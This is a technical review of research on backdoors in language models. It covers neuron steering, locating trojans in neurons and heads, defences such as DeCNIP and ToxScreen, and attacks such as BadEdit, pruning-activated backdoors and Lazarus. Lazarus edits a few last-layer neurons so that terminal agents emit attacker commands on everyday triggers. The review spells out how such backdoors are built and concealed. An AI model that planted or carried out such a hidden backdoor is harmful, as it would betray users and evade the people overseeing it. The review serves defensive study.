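ABS needs no trigger because it forces neurons to activate. This is harder in a language model because there is no short list of labels to watch, and a strong enough push on almost any neuron makes the model produce repetitive or scrambled text. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, studied when a push on one neuron changes the model's behaviour before it ruins the text. Liu is also the first author of *Perturbation Probing*.

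The intervention adds a multiple of the neuron's down vector to the residual stream r:

new residual stream = r + t × down

The number t is the dose. Later layers rescale the stream before reading it, so they mostly register its direction and not its length. The effect of a dose therefore depends on how long the added vector is compared with r. Liu calls the dose at which the two are equally long the coherence budget:

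B = length of r / length of down

The down vector is usually almost perpendicular to r. The alignment between the new stream and the down vector, which is the cosine of the angle between them, is then

alignment = g / √(1 + g²), where g = t / B

For example, if r has length 100 and the down vector has length 2, the budget is 50. A dose of 15 gives an alignment of 0.29, 50 gives 0.71, and 75 gives 0.83. This formula follows from the geometry, and Liu's measurements in six models matched it to about two decimal places.

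On this scale, the behaviour changes at one threshold and the text collapses at another. Liu calls the first threshold the "trigger", but "switching point" is clearer because the threshold is the strength of a push, not an input pattern. If the switching point is below the collapse point, the range between them is the control window. Otherwise, no push on that neuron changes the behaviour while leaving the text readable.

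The clearest examples are harmless changes that need no human judgement to score.

| Neuron | Effect of pushing it | Switching point | Collapse point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B | Answers English questions in Chinese | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| 2493 in layer 16 of Qwen3.5-2B | Multiplies instead of adding | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| 13312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B | Multiplies instead of adding | 0.3–0.4 | 0.84 |

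For the first neuron, the window runs from about a third of the coherence budget to one and a half times it. Within that window, the model answered in Chinese on all 12 test prompts, even when instructed to use only English. The Llama neuron turned "3 + 4 =" into "3 × 4 = 12". For each of the two neurons, Liu also pushed ten random neurons from the same layer with similar coherence budgets, and none changed the language or the operation.

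These results show that one neuron can be enough to switch a behaviour, but not that the model normally uses that neuron to do so. *Perturbation Probing* found that removing up to 200 language neurons from a Qwen model did not change its language. Both can be true because a model can respond to a strong artificial signal that it doesn't need in ordinary use. The signal may also be stronger than any prompt can produce, a problem that ABS had with benign neurons in image classifiers.

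A gradient score can overlook neurons like these because it measures the effect of a very small push. Near zero, the change in the model's preference for the new behaviour is roughly

change ≈ α × alignment + ½ × β × alignment²

where α is the gradient and β measures how the curve bends. If α is 0 and β is 40, an alignment of 0.05 changes the preference by only 0.05, but an alignment of 0.3 changes it by 1.8. In a pool of 61 neurons, the gradient ranked the Llama arithmetic neuron last. Liu tried to calculate switching points from β, without success, and a search for neurons with a high β in two Qwen models found no new arithmetic switch.

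### How well the predictions held up

Collapse points are easier to predict. When Liu pushed 24 random neurons in each of several models, the text collapsed at an average of 1.4 to 1.7 times the budget in the Qwen and Llama models, but at only 0.31 times in Gemma-3-4B. In Gemma, a single dimension accounts for almost all of the residual stream's length, so a push that is small relative to that length can overwhelm the other dimensions.

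Liu then predicted the collapse points of 15 other neurons before testing them. The predictions used the weights, one run on ordinary text and the earlier averages for each model family. The mean error was 0.14 on the alignment scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.23. The error fell to about 0.07 when Liu left out the last fifth of each network's layers. These 15 neurons were chosen to affect a model's safety behaviour, and other 2026 work also reports single neurons that do so.

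An error of 0.14 is modest on a scale from 0 to 1, but a much simpler rule does equally well on Liu's published results. Guessing 0.83 for every Qwen and Llama neuron and 0.30 for both Gemma neurons, as the rough family averages imply, also gives a mean error of 0.14. (Both figures cover 14 neurons, because Liu's table has no predicted collapse point for the fifteenth.) The test therefore supports the coherence budget as a sensible unit for doses, but provides no evidence that the finer adjustments for individual neurons improved the predictions.

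Liu also predicted whether each of the 15 neurons had a control window, and was right for 11. Always answering "yes" would have been right for 10. One extra correct answer is no real evidence of predictive skill, so Liu treats the error in the collapse points as the main result. The only neurons that Liu correctly predicted to have no window were the two in Gemma.

In Qwen2.5-3B, a contrastive screen combined with a filter for neurons likely to collapse the text found all four neurons already known to control a behaviour. The 20 neurons with the highest gradient scores included none of these four, and 15 of the 20 had no useful effect.

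Four neurons in one model are a small sample, and the comparison probably favours the contrastive screen. Liu found most of the paper's controlling neurons by contrastive search, so neurons that only a gradient method would reveal were less likely to be known. Six controlling neurons in Llama-3.1-8B all ranked among the top 50 of 301,056 by difference in activation, but this result has the same problem, because five of the six had come from a contrastive search. The screen also produced many false positives, since 18 other high-ranking neurons failed the later tests.

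The comparison also covers only a simple gradient for the next token, and Liu does not extend the claim to integrated gradients. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu removed the 50 neurons that each method ranked highest in six models and measured how much a trained behaviour weakened. Integrated gradients had the largest effect in four models and the contrastive score in one, and the sixth had no clear winner. Removing neurons is a different test from pushing them, so this doesn't contradict the result of four against none, but it gives no reason to prefer contrastive scores in general.

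Not every behaviour has a neuron that can switch it. Liu looked for one that would make Llama-3.1-8B answer in JSON, a structured data format, instead of prose. Liu quickly tested all 57,344 neurons in four layers and found many that made an opening brace more likely. None of the best candidates made the model produce valid JSON on most prompts, although it did so every time the prompt asked for JSON. A search of 1,200 neurons for one that reverses the order of a sorted list also failed.

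## Whether a trained-in backdoor sits in a few neurons (2022–2026)

An attacker who poisons training data cannot choose which neurons carry the backdoor, and nothing in training particularly favors using only a few. In Wu and Wang's digit classifier, the number of neurons involved varied greatly between layers.

Research teams have traced trained-in backdoors in language models to 0.1% of the neurons, 3% of the attention heads, a few early feed-forward layers, and parts that the model also uses for ordinary work. The teams used different payloads, models and tests, so their results are hard to compare directly.

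### Turning down a thousandth of the neurons

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, make one of the strongest claims that a backdoor sits in a few neurons. (They are not the team behind the one-bit attack.) Their method, DeCNIP, is for a defender who has the model's weights but neither the training data nor the trigger. In all their tests, the backdoor was designed to make the model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse.

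Li and colleagues had noticed that in the middle layers of a backdoored Llama-2-7B-Chat, a harmful request with the trigger produces activations that shift towards those of a harmless request. DeCNIP looks for any string that has a similar effect, and then for the neurons that respond to it:

1. **Search.** The defender starts with a neutral string of three tokens and swaps tokens, guided by gradients, to bring the model's output on harmful requests closer to its output on harmless ones. The defender keeps strings that make the model answer enough of the harmful requests.
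2. **Compare.** The defender averages each neuron's activation over harmful requests with the strings, and over harmful and harmless requests without them.
3. **Select.** Neurons whose averages differ enough become "backdoor critical neurons".
4. **Damp.** The defender multiplies the selected neurons' weights by 0.1.

If both averages are positive, the selection rule is

triggered − normal > η and (triggered − normal) / normal > λ

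For Llama-2-7B, η is 1 and λ is 0.25. A neuron whose average rises from 2 to 3.5 qualifies, but a rise from 8 to 9.5 is not enough because it is only 19%, less than the 25% set by λ. Where values can be negative, a neuron also qualifies if its average changes sign and moves by more than η.

This is a contrastive score, and the search provides the triggered prompts that a defender would otherwise lack. DeCNIP applies the rule separately to the outputs of the gate, up and down weights. The outputs of the down weights are entries of the vector that a layer adds to the residual stream, so some of DeCNIP's "neurons" are not MLP neurons.

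The table gives averages over four attacks, tested with the attackers' original triggers. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | HumanEval before | HumanEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 10.5% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 0.2% | 49.0% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 0.3% | 45.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.5% | 74.8% | 73.4% |
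| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 0.2% | 80.8% | 79.2% |

The mean ASR fell from 65.2% to 2.5%, a reduction of 96%. With the strings that DeCNIP itself had found, the mean fell to 2.9% according to the paper's summary, but its detailed results average 3.4%. Li and colleagues also tested a sixth model, Llama-2-70B, where the ASR fell from 56.5% to 7.3%, a reduction of 87%. The "more than 95%" in the paper's abstract therefore applies only to the five smaller models.

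Two of the four attacks edit weights directly, so they give no evidence about where training puts a backdoor. The other two fine-tune the model on poisoned examples, and for these DeCNIP reduced the mean attack success rate (ASR) from 74.2% to 2.7%. DeCNIP therefore works at least as well on trained-in backdoors of this kind as on those made by editing weights.

The search depends on information about the original trigger that a real defender would not have, because a string counted only if it reached 90% of that trigger's attack success rate. Most of the strings were gibberish unrelated to the planted triggers, although they worked about as often. Similar searches find strings that break the refusals of models with no backdoor. Li and colleagues do not report running their search on a clean model, so some of the strings may be general jailbreaks, and some of the selected neurons may belong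 to the model's ordinary refusal mechanism.

### Neurons that the model also needs

DeCNIP dampens neurons rather than removing them, although its name includes the word "pruning". Li and colleagues varied the damping factor in a Llama-3.1-8B model that had one of the fine-tuned backdoors. MT-Bench scores the quality of conversations from 1 to 10.

| Weights multiplied by | ASR | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
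|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 86.5% | 48.9% | 7.89 |
| 0.5 | 15.3% | 48.8% | 7.50 |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 48.5% | 7.45 |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 47.9% | 6.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 4.5% | 3.99 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2.31 |

Setting the selected neurons to zero almost eliminated the model's ability to write working code. These neurons are therefore not a separate compartment that training added for the backdoor. The backdoor seems to need them at close to full strength, while ordinary tasks need only a little of their output. (One table in the paper lists a factor of 0.01 as the setting, but the main results match 0.1.)

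Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so 0.1% of them is still about 460. Li and colleagues damped all the selected neurons together, so their results do not show whether ten would have been enough. They also report no comparison with the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

An earlier experiment did include random neurons. In *LLM Backdoor Activations Stick Together* (2024), Vörös, Gelman and colleagues planted their own trojans in Pythia and Llama 2, used them to rank neurons by importance, and added noise to the most important ones. They measured damage to the trojan by "unigram recall", presumably the share of the payload's words that still appeared in the output, and damage to the model on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

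| Model | Neurons with added noise | Trojan recall afterwards | Drop in LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | About 0.002% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama 2 | About 0.0013% | 5% | 3.5% |

Adding noise to random neurons stopped the trojans only when it made the models unusable, so choosing the right neurons mattered. With the right ones, far fewer were needed than in DeCNIP, although the two teams may have counted neurons differently.

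The noise also weakened trojans that were already in the models, which suggests that different backdoors share neurons. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) similarly found that when a defender adds known backdoors to a poisoned model, the known and unknown ones cluster together, mostly in the last layer. A defender could then locate an unknown backdoor by planting a known one, without guessing the trigger.

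### Heads that attend to the trigger

Other researchers have looked for backdoors in attention. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) compared clean and backdoored models that classify reviews. The backdoored models often had heads in which most tokens in a review gave the trigger more weight than they gave any other token, whatever the review was about.

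Among models trained on IMDb reviews, 86% of the backdoored ones and 1% of the clean ones had at least one attention head that shifted its attention from a separator, such as a full stop, to the trigger. The backdoored models had an average of about 26 such heads out of 96, assuming no head was counted twice, mostly in the last three of their 12 layers.

Lyu and colleagues then removed all the affected heads to test whether they caused the false labels. Accuracy on triggered reviews rose by 22 to 32 percentage points, depending on the dataset. But the backdoors had originally worked on at least 97% of these reviews, so the models still misclassified about two thirds of them or more. Much of the backdoor's effect must therefore have come from other parts of the model.

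Yu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (2026), got a much larger effect from a smaller share of heads. (They are a different group from the team that studied super weights.) They scored heads by their effect on the payload instead of by what they attend to. *SafeSeek* (2026) gives the formula:

score(head) = average over triggered inputs of [p(payload) − p(payload with the head set to zero)]

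Ablating the top 3% of heads (about 31 in a model with 1,024) reduced the attack success rate by more than 90% in fine-tuned language models. The models and backdoors differed from those in the BERT study, but the comparison suggests that a head can attend to a trigger without passing on much of its effect. Computing this score also requires triggered inputs, which a defender usually lacks.

From these heads, Yu and colleagues computed a single vector that controls the backdoor. Intervening with it at one point in the network raised the attack success rate to almost 100% on clean inputs or lowered it to almost 0% on triggered ones. This is evidence for a single direction in the residual stream, not for a single neuron, because many heads and neurons can write in the same direction.

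The number of heads involved also depends on the attacker and the trigger. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), the attacker chooses how many heads to train to attend to the trigger, and this number hardly affects the ASR. A trigger that is a sentence structure or writing style has no single token for the heads to attend to. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) gives this as the reason PURE, a defence that prunes heads according to their attention, works less well against such triggers. In Li and colleagues' tests, PURE still left an average ASR of 31.8% and roughly halved the models' MT-Bench scores.

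### Early layers and borrowed circuits

Lamparth and Reuel compared whole layers in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters, 24 blocks) to write toxic text after a three-word trigger phrase. They measured attack success rate (ASR) as the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier gave the output, which was only 0.29 even with the trigger.

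To test a layer, they replaced its output with the average of its outputs on inputs without the trigger. This removes the layer's response to the trigger but keeps its usual contribution, so it disrupts the model less than setting the output to zero.

| Layer output replaced by its average | ASR with the trigger |
|---|---|
| None | 0.29 |
| Feed-forward layer 2 | 0.16 |
| Feed-forward layer 3 | 0.13 |
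| Feed-forward layer 4 | 0.19 |
| Feed-forward layer 6 | 0.13 |
| Feed-forward layers 2 and 3 together | 0.12 |
| Any one attention layer from 2 to 8 | 0.23 to 0.29 |

Replacing either part of the first block made the text incoherent, and replacing layers 9 to 24 had no significant effect. The backdoor therefore depended on several early feed-forward layers, and replacing two of them left more than a third of the original attack success rate. Each of these layers has 4,096 MLP neurons, and the experiment cannot show how many contributed to the backdoor.

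A three-layer toy model, trained on sequences of positive and negative words, had a much simpler backdoor. Lamparth and Reuel replaced a whole feed-forward layer with an operation that reads and writes along one direction, tuned its strength to match the original behaviour, and found that the trigger worked as before. In GPT-2 Medium, using two directions in each of layers 2 and 3 raised the attack success rate from 0.12 to only 0.19. Backdoors in small models may therefore look more concentrated than those in larger ones.

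They also froze one feed-forward layer during the poisoned fine-tuning. The attack success rate fell to between 0.12 and 0.14, whether they froze layer 2 or layer 22. Replacing late layers had no significant effect on the finished backdoor, so a layer can help install a backdoor during training even if the backdoor doesn't depend on it afterwards.

Fine-tuning adds a backdoor to a model that already works. When the poisoned examples are present from pretraining, the backdoor develops alongside the model's abilities. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues studied this case in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), using three Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. In these models, Latin phrases switch the output from English to French or German.

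They ran each model on English text followed by either the real trigger or a fake Latin phrase of the same length. In the run with the fake phrase, they replaced one head's output with its average from runs with the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the first French or German token became. They then repeated the procedure without triggers, using French or German text in place of the real trigger and English text in place of the fake one. This gave two lists of ten heads, one for the trigger and one for ordinary processing of French or German.

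To compare the lists, Lasnier and colleagues used the Jaccard index:

J = heads on both lists ÷ heads on at least one list

Two lists of ten that share five heads have an index of 5/15, or 0.33. Across the models and both languages, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. The index expected by chance is below 0.01.

Removing the shared heads made German continuations harder to predict, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. Removing them had no significant effect on French in the two larger models, perhaps because those models were trained on so much French that they produce it by default. The heads clearly overlap for both languages, but the evidence that they are necessary is stronger for German.

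The trigger's signal formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, and then influenced attention heads that the model already used for choosing a language. Removing those heads could damage the model's ordinary use of German. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors also use existing parts of the model, but DeCNIP's failure when it sets neurons to zero suggests that some do.

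### Eight hundred backdoored models

The studies so far each used few payloads. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 models by fine-tuning six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, trigger or clean copy of the model, and does not know whether the model has a backdoor.

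There are four payloads:

- **Refusal.** The model answers harmful requests.
- **Misclassification.** It labels harmful requests as safe.
- **Sentiment.** It answers ordinary questions in an extremely negative tone.
- **Entity steering.** It is negative about one named person.

The triggers include the word "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", various ways of naming Joe Biden, and questions in Gen Z slang. For entity steering, the trigger is a mention of the person. In most models, poisoned examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

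Not every backdoor worked. The table gives the strongest one for each payload in four of the six models, with the rate on inputs without the trigger in brackets.

| Payload | Llama-3.2-1B | OLMo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 38% (11%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 40% (0%) |
| Misclassification | 100% (13%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 96% (8%) |
| Sentiment | 83% (2%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 8% (1%) |
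| Entity steering | 95% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

Hughes and colleagues tried to recover the triggers in two ways. In one, a token look-up, they inserted the real trigger and each of about 24,000 random tokens into about 150 prompts, then ranked the tokens by attack success rate (ASR). The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 test cases and in the top three in 17.

Hughes and colleagues made the look-up much easier by putting the trigger in the candidate pool themselves and inserting every candidate where the trigger had been in training. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens, so a random pool of 24,000 would include a given one-token trigger less than a fifth of the time. Each sweep also takes some 3.6 million responses, and longer triggers would require a far larger pool.

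Even when the real trigger ranks first, it may be hard to tell apart from other tokens. On Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens made the classifier label harmful requests as safe, so the real trigger did not stand out. In a refusal test on the same model, the trigger ranked 345th. On a Llama-3.1-8B model with the Biden backdoor, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, with attack success rates of up to 97%.

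The other approach was gradient search, which builds a short string by repeatedly swapping tokens to make the payload more likely. None of the three versions recovered a planted trigger; they found general jailbreaks instead. DeCNIP's search is based on one of these methods, so this result supports the suspicion about its strings.

To separate real triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how strongly the input and the weights interact in producing a behaviour. For refusal, they call this coupling σ₁ and compare its value with and without a candidate string c:

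ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

σ₁ measures how much a small change to the input can alter the effect of the weights on the model's internal refusal signal. Planted triggers tended to reduce σ₁ more than jailbreaks did. Discarding candidates with ρ above 0.80 removed most false triggers and almost no real ones. This measure covers all the weights in the last several blocks together, so it can identify a trigger without locating any neuron.

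### Pruning half a model

Hughes and colleagues also tested whether pruning destroys backdoors before it destroys general ability. They removed attention heads, feed-forward layers or individual weights, and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives a score of about 0.25. Values in the table are approximate.

| Backdoor | What they removed | ASR before | ASR after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
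|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Half the attention heads | 21% | 10% | 0.58 | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal | Half the feed-forward layers | 21% | 7% | 0.58 | 0.43–0.45 |
| Refusal | Half of all weights | 21% | 2% | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Sentiment | Half the heads or feed-forward layers | 46% | 26% | 0.58 | 0.44 |

They conclude that refusal backdoors are sparser than general ability and that sentiment backdoors are at least as widely distributed as general ability. The difference between the two backdoors is smaller than this suggests. Removing half the heads or feed-forward layers lowered the refusal ASR by 52% to 67% and the sentiment ASR by 43%, while MMLU accuracy above the guessing level fell by about 42% in both cases. The sentiment backdoor therefore weakened at about the same rate as general ability, and the refusal backdoor weakened somewhat faster.

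Part of that gap may come from how success is measured rather than from where the backdoor is. A refusal backdoor counts as successful only if the model answers a harmful request competently, which a damaged model may no longer be able to do, while a sentiment backdoor only has to produce gloomy text.

At 90% pruning, MMLU accuracy fell to chance, yet the sentiment ASR rose to between 61% and 81%. Hughes and colleagues take this as a sign that the backdoor persists and sometimes grows stronger. But another language model judged the sentiment, and it may have rated broken text as negative. The paper does not report the rate without the trigger at this level of pruning, which would show whether the trigger still had an effect.

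Pruning can even introduce the harmful behaviour. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, showed that an attacker can publish a model that seems harmless until a user prunes it with standard memory-saving tools. Depending on the attack, the pruned model answered up to 95.7% of harmful requests, refused up to 98.7% of harmless ones, or inserted content chosen by the attacker up to 99.5% of the time. A defender who prunes an untrusted model therefore needs to test the pruned version as well.

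### Payload, training or test

The payload probably explains some of the disagreement. All of DeCNIP's results concern refusal, which other methods can also switch off. *ToxScreen* gives further evidence that refusal is different. In it, Hughes and colleagues tried to hide backdoors by penalising any change in a model's activations on inputs without the trigger. Sentiment backdoors still reached an average ASR of about 68%, excluding an 8-billion-parameter model that the procedure ruined. Refusal backdoors reached only about 9%, compared with 39% without the penalty. Unlike changing the tone, disabling refusal seems to require a change that also shows on ordinary inputs.

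The effect of training is harder to isolate because the Gaperon backdoors, which come from pretraining, also have different payloads from the others, which come from fine-tuning. None of these studies installs the same backdoor both ways and looks for it with the same method. The backdoors also differ in strength. The refusal backdoors in the pruning experiment averaged 21% before pruning, while DeCNIP's started at 65%.

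The choice of test probably matters most. Hughes and colleagues removed whole heads and layers, which is too coarse to detect a few hundred important neurons scattered across the model. DeCNIP selects such neurons, but whether the backdoor seems separable depends on how much the defender weakens them. Reducing them to a tenth of their strength removes the backdoor but leaves the model able to write code, whereas setting them to zero also removes that ability. Applying DeCNIP to the sentiment models in *ToxScreen*, with an equal number of random neurons for comparison, would help separate the effect of the payload from that of the test.

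## Backdoors written into a few neurons of a language model (2024–2026)

Attackers can also edit a language model's weights directly, as Hong, Carlini and Kurakin did with image classifiers in 2021. One method from 2024 changed tens of millions of weights, but some attacks published in November 2026 needed only one to seven neurons.

### A backdoor as an edited fact

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *BadEdit*, started from research on correcting facts in a language model without retraining it. (This team is separate from the ones behind DeCNIP and the one-bit attack.) That research treats a feed-forward layer as a memory. The neurons' activations on a phrase such as "The capital of Ireland is" form a key, k, and the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream is the value stored under that key:

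v = W k

The columns of the matrix W are the neurons' down vectors. To change a fact, an editor alters W so that the same key produces a different value.

Suppose W has a single row, (1, 1), and the key is (2, 1), which gives a value of 3. Adding (2, 1) to the row makes it (3, 2) and raises the value to 8. The key (1, −2) still gives −1, because it is perpendicular to the edited key. But the key (1, 0) overlaps with the edited key, so its value rises from 1 to 3. An edit can therefore disturb any input whose key resembles the edited key.

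A trigger is harder to store than a fact because its key depends on the sentence around it. Li and colleagues used 15 short texts containing the trigger, each with its own key, so the edit would work in other sentences too. They included the same texts without the trigger to preserve the model's performance on the ordinary task. The trigger was the rare string "tq", and the payload was the label "Negative" for film reviews or "Sports" for news articles.

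| | GPT-2-XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the model | 1.5 billion | 6 billion |
| Weights in the edited matrices | 31 million | 200 million |
| ASR on film reviews | 100% | 100% |
| ASR on film reviews after clean fine-tuning | 100% | 89.3% |
| ASR on news articles | 99.95% | 100% |
| ASR on news articles after clean fine-tuning | 99.9% | 85.1% |

The edit took two minutes for GPT-2-XL and about six for GPT-J. With two labelled examples in the prompt, clean accuracy on film reviews changed by at most 0.11 percentage points. When Li and colleagues instead fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on 15 poisoned examples, the attack success rate was only 74%, and the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test fell by about a quarter.

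A backdoor with a less specific payload, which made the models respond negatively to any topic, was easier to weaken. It worked on 96% to 97% of triggered prompts at first, but on only 82% to 84% after the models were trained on ordinary instructions.

BadEdit needs very little data, but it changes 2% to 3% of the model, spread over three feed-forward layers. In GPT-2-XL, it worked best in the middle of the network and noticeably worse in the first ten or last five layers. It probably does worse near the end because it changes a layer's output at the trigger's own token, and later attention layers have to carry that change to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. After an edit in the last few layers, hardly any attention layers remain to do this.

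### Dormant neurons in the last layer

Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft developed Lazarus, an attack that makes its change at the position where the model is about to generate its next token. The result no longer has to pass between tokens, so the attacker can use the last feed-forward layer.

The attack targets agents that run commands on a computer. The attacker can change the checkpoint but does not control the program that runs the agent or the instructions that program gives the model. The trigger can be in the user's request or in text that appears during the task, such as the output of a command. In the main experiments, one trigger was the sentence "This task is for Livia." The others were everyday strings such as "django", the name of a web framework, so a filter for odd-looking text would not catch them.

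As in the one-neuron Llama edit, the trigger is easier to recognise in the last layer, and no later layer can counteract the change. The edit also leaves all earlier layers unchanged, so for any text, the edited neurons receive the same input as in the original model. This makes the effect of each change much easier to calculate.

Zeng and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the residual stream just before the last feed-forward layer to check whether the trigger was recognisable there. The classifiers distinguished triggered from ordinary contexts with over 96% accuracy in all three models they studied. Some of that accuracy came from other cues, because classifiers still did better than chance when the researchers cut off each context before the trigger appeared. Tasks that mention "django" tend to have other things in common.

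The attacker overwrites dormant neurons, but small weights are not a reliable sign of dormancy. Zeng and colleagues instead looked for groups of neurons that could be silenced together without changing the model's predictions on ordinary text by much. In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an agent model from Nvidia, and in Qwen3.6-27B, silencing 128 neurons in the last layer changed the predictions by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of less than 0.001. An attack needs fewer than ten neurons, far fewer than these 128 or the more than 12,000 in Nemotron's last layer.

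Whether a neuron counts as dormant depends on the text used to test it. One that does nothing on short prompts might matter in a long agent session, so the attacker needs to test on a broad sample of ordinary text.

### One neuron for each token

A neuron's down vector is fixed, so when the neuron fires, it always pushes the output scores in the same direction. This is enough to force one chosen token. To force a longer payload, Lazarus uses a chain of neurons, one per token. Each neuron's gate responds to the trigger together with the part of the payload the model has already generated.

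For example, suppose that the payload is "All clear now" and that each word is one token.

| Text so far | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | Almost inactive | Almost inactive | Almost inactive | The model's usual choice |
| Trigger | Fires | Almost inactive | Almost inactive | All |
| Trigger, then "All" | Almost inactive | Fires | Almost inactive | clear |
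| Trigger, then "All clear" | Almost inactive | Almost inactive | Fires | now |

The basic construction points the gate and up vectors in the same direction, so that the neuron can never subtract its down vector. Both dot products then equal the same number z, and the activation is

silu(z) × z = z² / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

which is never negative. If z is 6 when the neuron should fire and −6 otherwise, the activations are about 36 and 0.09. Doubling the gate and up vectors changes them to about 144 and 0.0009. Larger weights therefore make the neuron both stronger on the trigger and quieter elsewhere, as long as z has the right sign. They can also give the edit away to someone who inspects the weights.

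One neuron per payload token is enough, and sometimes fewer will do. The backdoor needs no neuron for a token the model would have written anyway. One neuron might also promote two different tokens, because it writes opposite vectors when its activation is positive at one position and negative at another. Zeng and colleagues prove that a payload of P tokens requires at least P neurons, but only under an extra assumption that they describe as strong.

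The number of neurons limits the length of the payload, but not the harm it can do. A short command can download and run a much longer program with all the permissions the user has given the agent.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem behind Lazarus has two parts. The first concerns whether the attack is possible, and it rests on three assumptions:

- **Direct output.** The last feed-forward layer adds its output straight to the residual stream.
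- **Distinct positions.** The layer's inputs at the P payload positions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.
- **Reachable tokens.** For every payload token, some direction in the residual stream makes it the highest-scoring token.

Under these assumptions, some choice of weights for P neurons makes the model write the whole payload, provided it always picks the most probable token. The proof scales up the edited neurons until their effect outweighs everything else in the stream.

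The second part concerns ordinary text and requires a stronger assumption. For each payload position, there must be a direction whose dot product with the layer's input is clearly positive at that position and clearly negative on all the ordinary text considered and at every other payload position. The attacker can then make the new neurons as quiet as desired on that text. What remains is the effect of having overwritten the old neurons. If silencing those neurons changes the predictions by an average divergence of κ, then

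average shift in next-token probabilities ≤ √(κ/2) + ε

Here the shift is the total variation distance, the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others, and ε can be any positive number. With κ = 0.001, the first term is about 0.022, so on average at most about 2% of the probability moves.

The guarantee covers only a finite set of ordinary texts chosen in advance, not other texts a user might enter. It limits the average shift across those texts, so leakage is still possible. It also guarantees the payload in only one specified context, so experiments must test whether the trigger works in new ones. The theorem does not apply directly to Gemma-4-31B, the third model in the study, because that model rescales the layer's output before adding it.

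The linear classifiers make the separation assumption plausible but do not prove it. The classifiers separated triggered contexts from ordinary ones, but the theorem requires a separate direction for every payload position. Their threshold was also adjustable, while the theorem fixes it at zero.

### How well Lazarus worked

The payload in the main experiments, a harmless command that prints a marker, needed seven neurons in Nemotron and six in Qwen. The table gives the results for triggers that appear during the task. Divergence measures how much the edited model's predictions on ordinary text differ from the original model's.

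| Model | Edited neurons | Examples used to fit them | ASR | Leakage | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0% | 0.0024 |

In Nemotron, the attack already worked with 23 examples, and adding more mainly reduced the side effects. In Qwen, the side effects were small from the start, and adding more examples mainly raised the attack success rate.

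The attack used more data than the figure of 23 examples suggests. Zeng and colleagues chose the neurons using the full set of ordinary training examples and picked the settings on a separate validation set. They limited only the final fitting of the neurons to 23 examples.

These results come from a version of the attack that refines the chosen neurons by gradient descent, although the paper describes the attack as requiring no model training. Without refinement, the side effects could be severe. In Nemotron, the unrefined edit had a divergence of 2.8 on ordinary text, compared with 0.0022 after refinement. The refinement changes only the chosen neurons' weights, so it takes far less computing power than fine-tuning the model.

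To measure most of these success rates, Zeng and colleagues gave the model a saved agent session that included the trigger, then checked its prediction at each payload position while supplying the correct earlier tokens. In real use, an agent works from a context shaped by its own previous actions and may pick a less probable token at random.

They also tested Nemotron with text it generated itself, starting from a recorded context and allowing at most two responses. Nemotron wrote the complete payload in 98.9% of runs when the trigger was in the request and in 98.7% when it was in the later text. This is good evidence for Nemotron, but they report no such test for Qwen or Gemma.

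The payload also leaked in the free-running test, appearing in about three of the 2,169 runs without the later-text trigger (0.14%). It had not appeared in any of the same number of runs with recorded contexts. Zero in 2,169 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.14% (at 95% confidence), so the two tests do not conflict.

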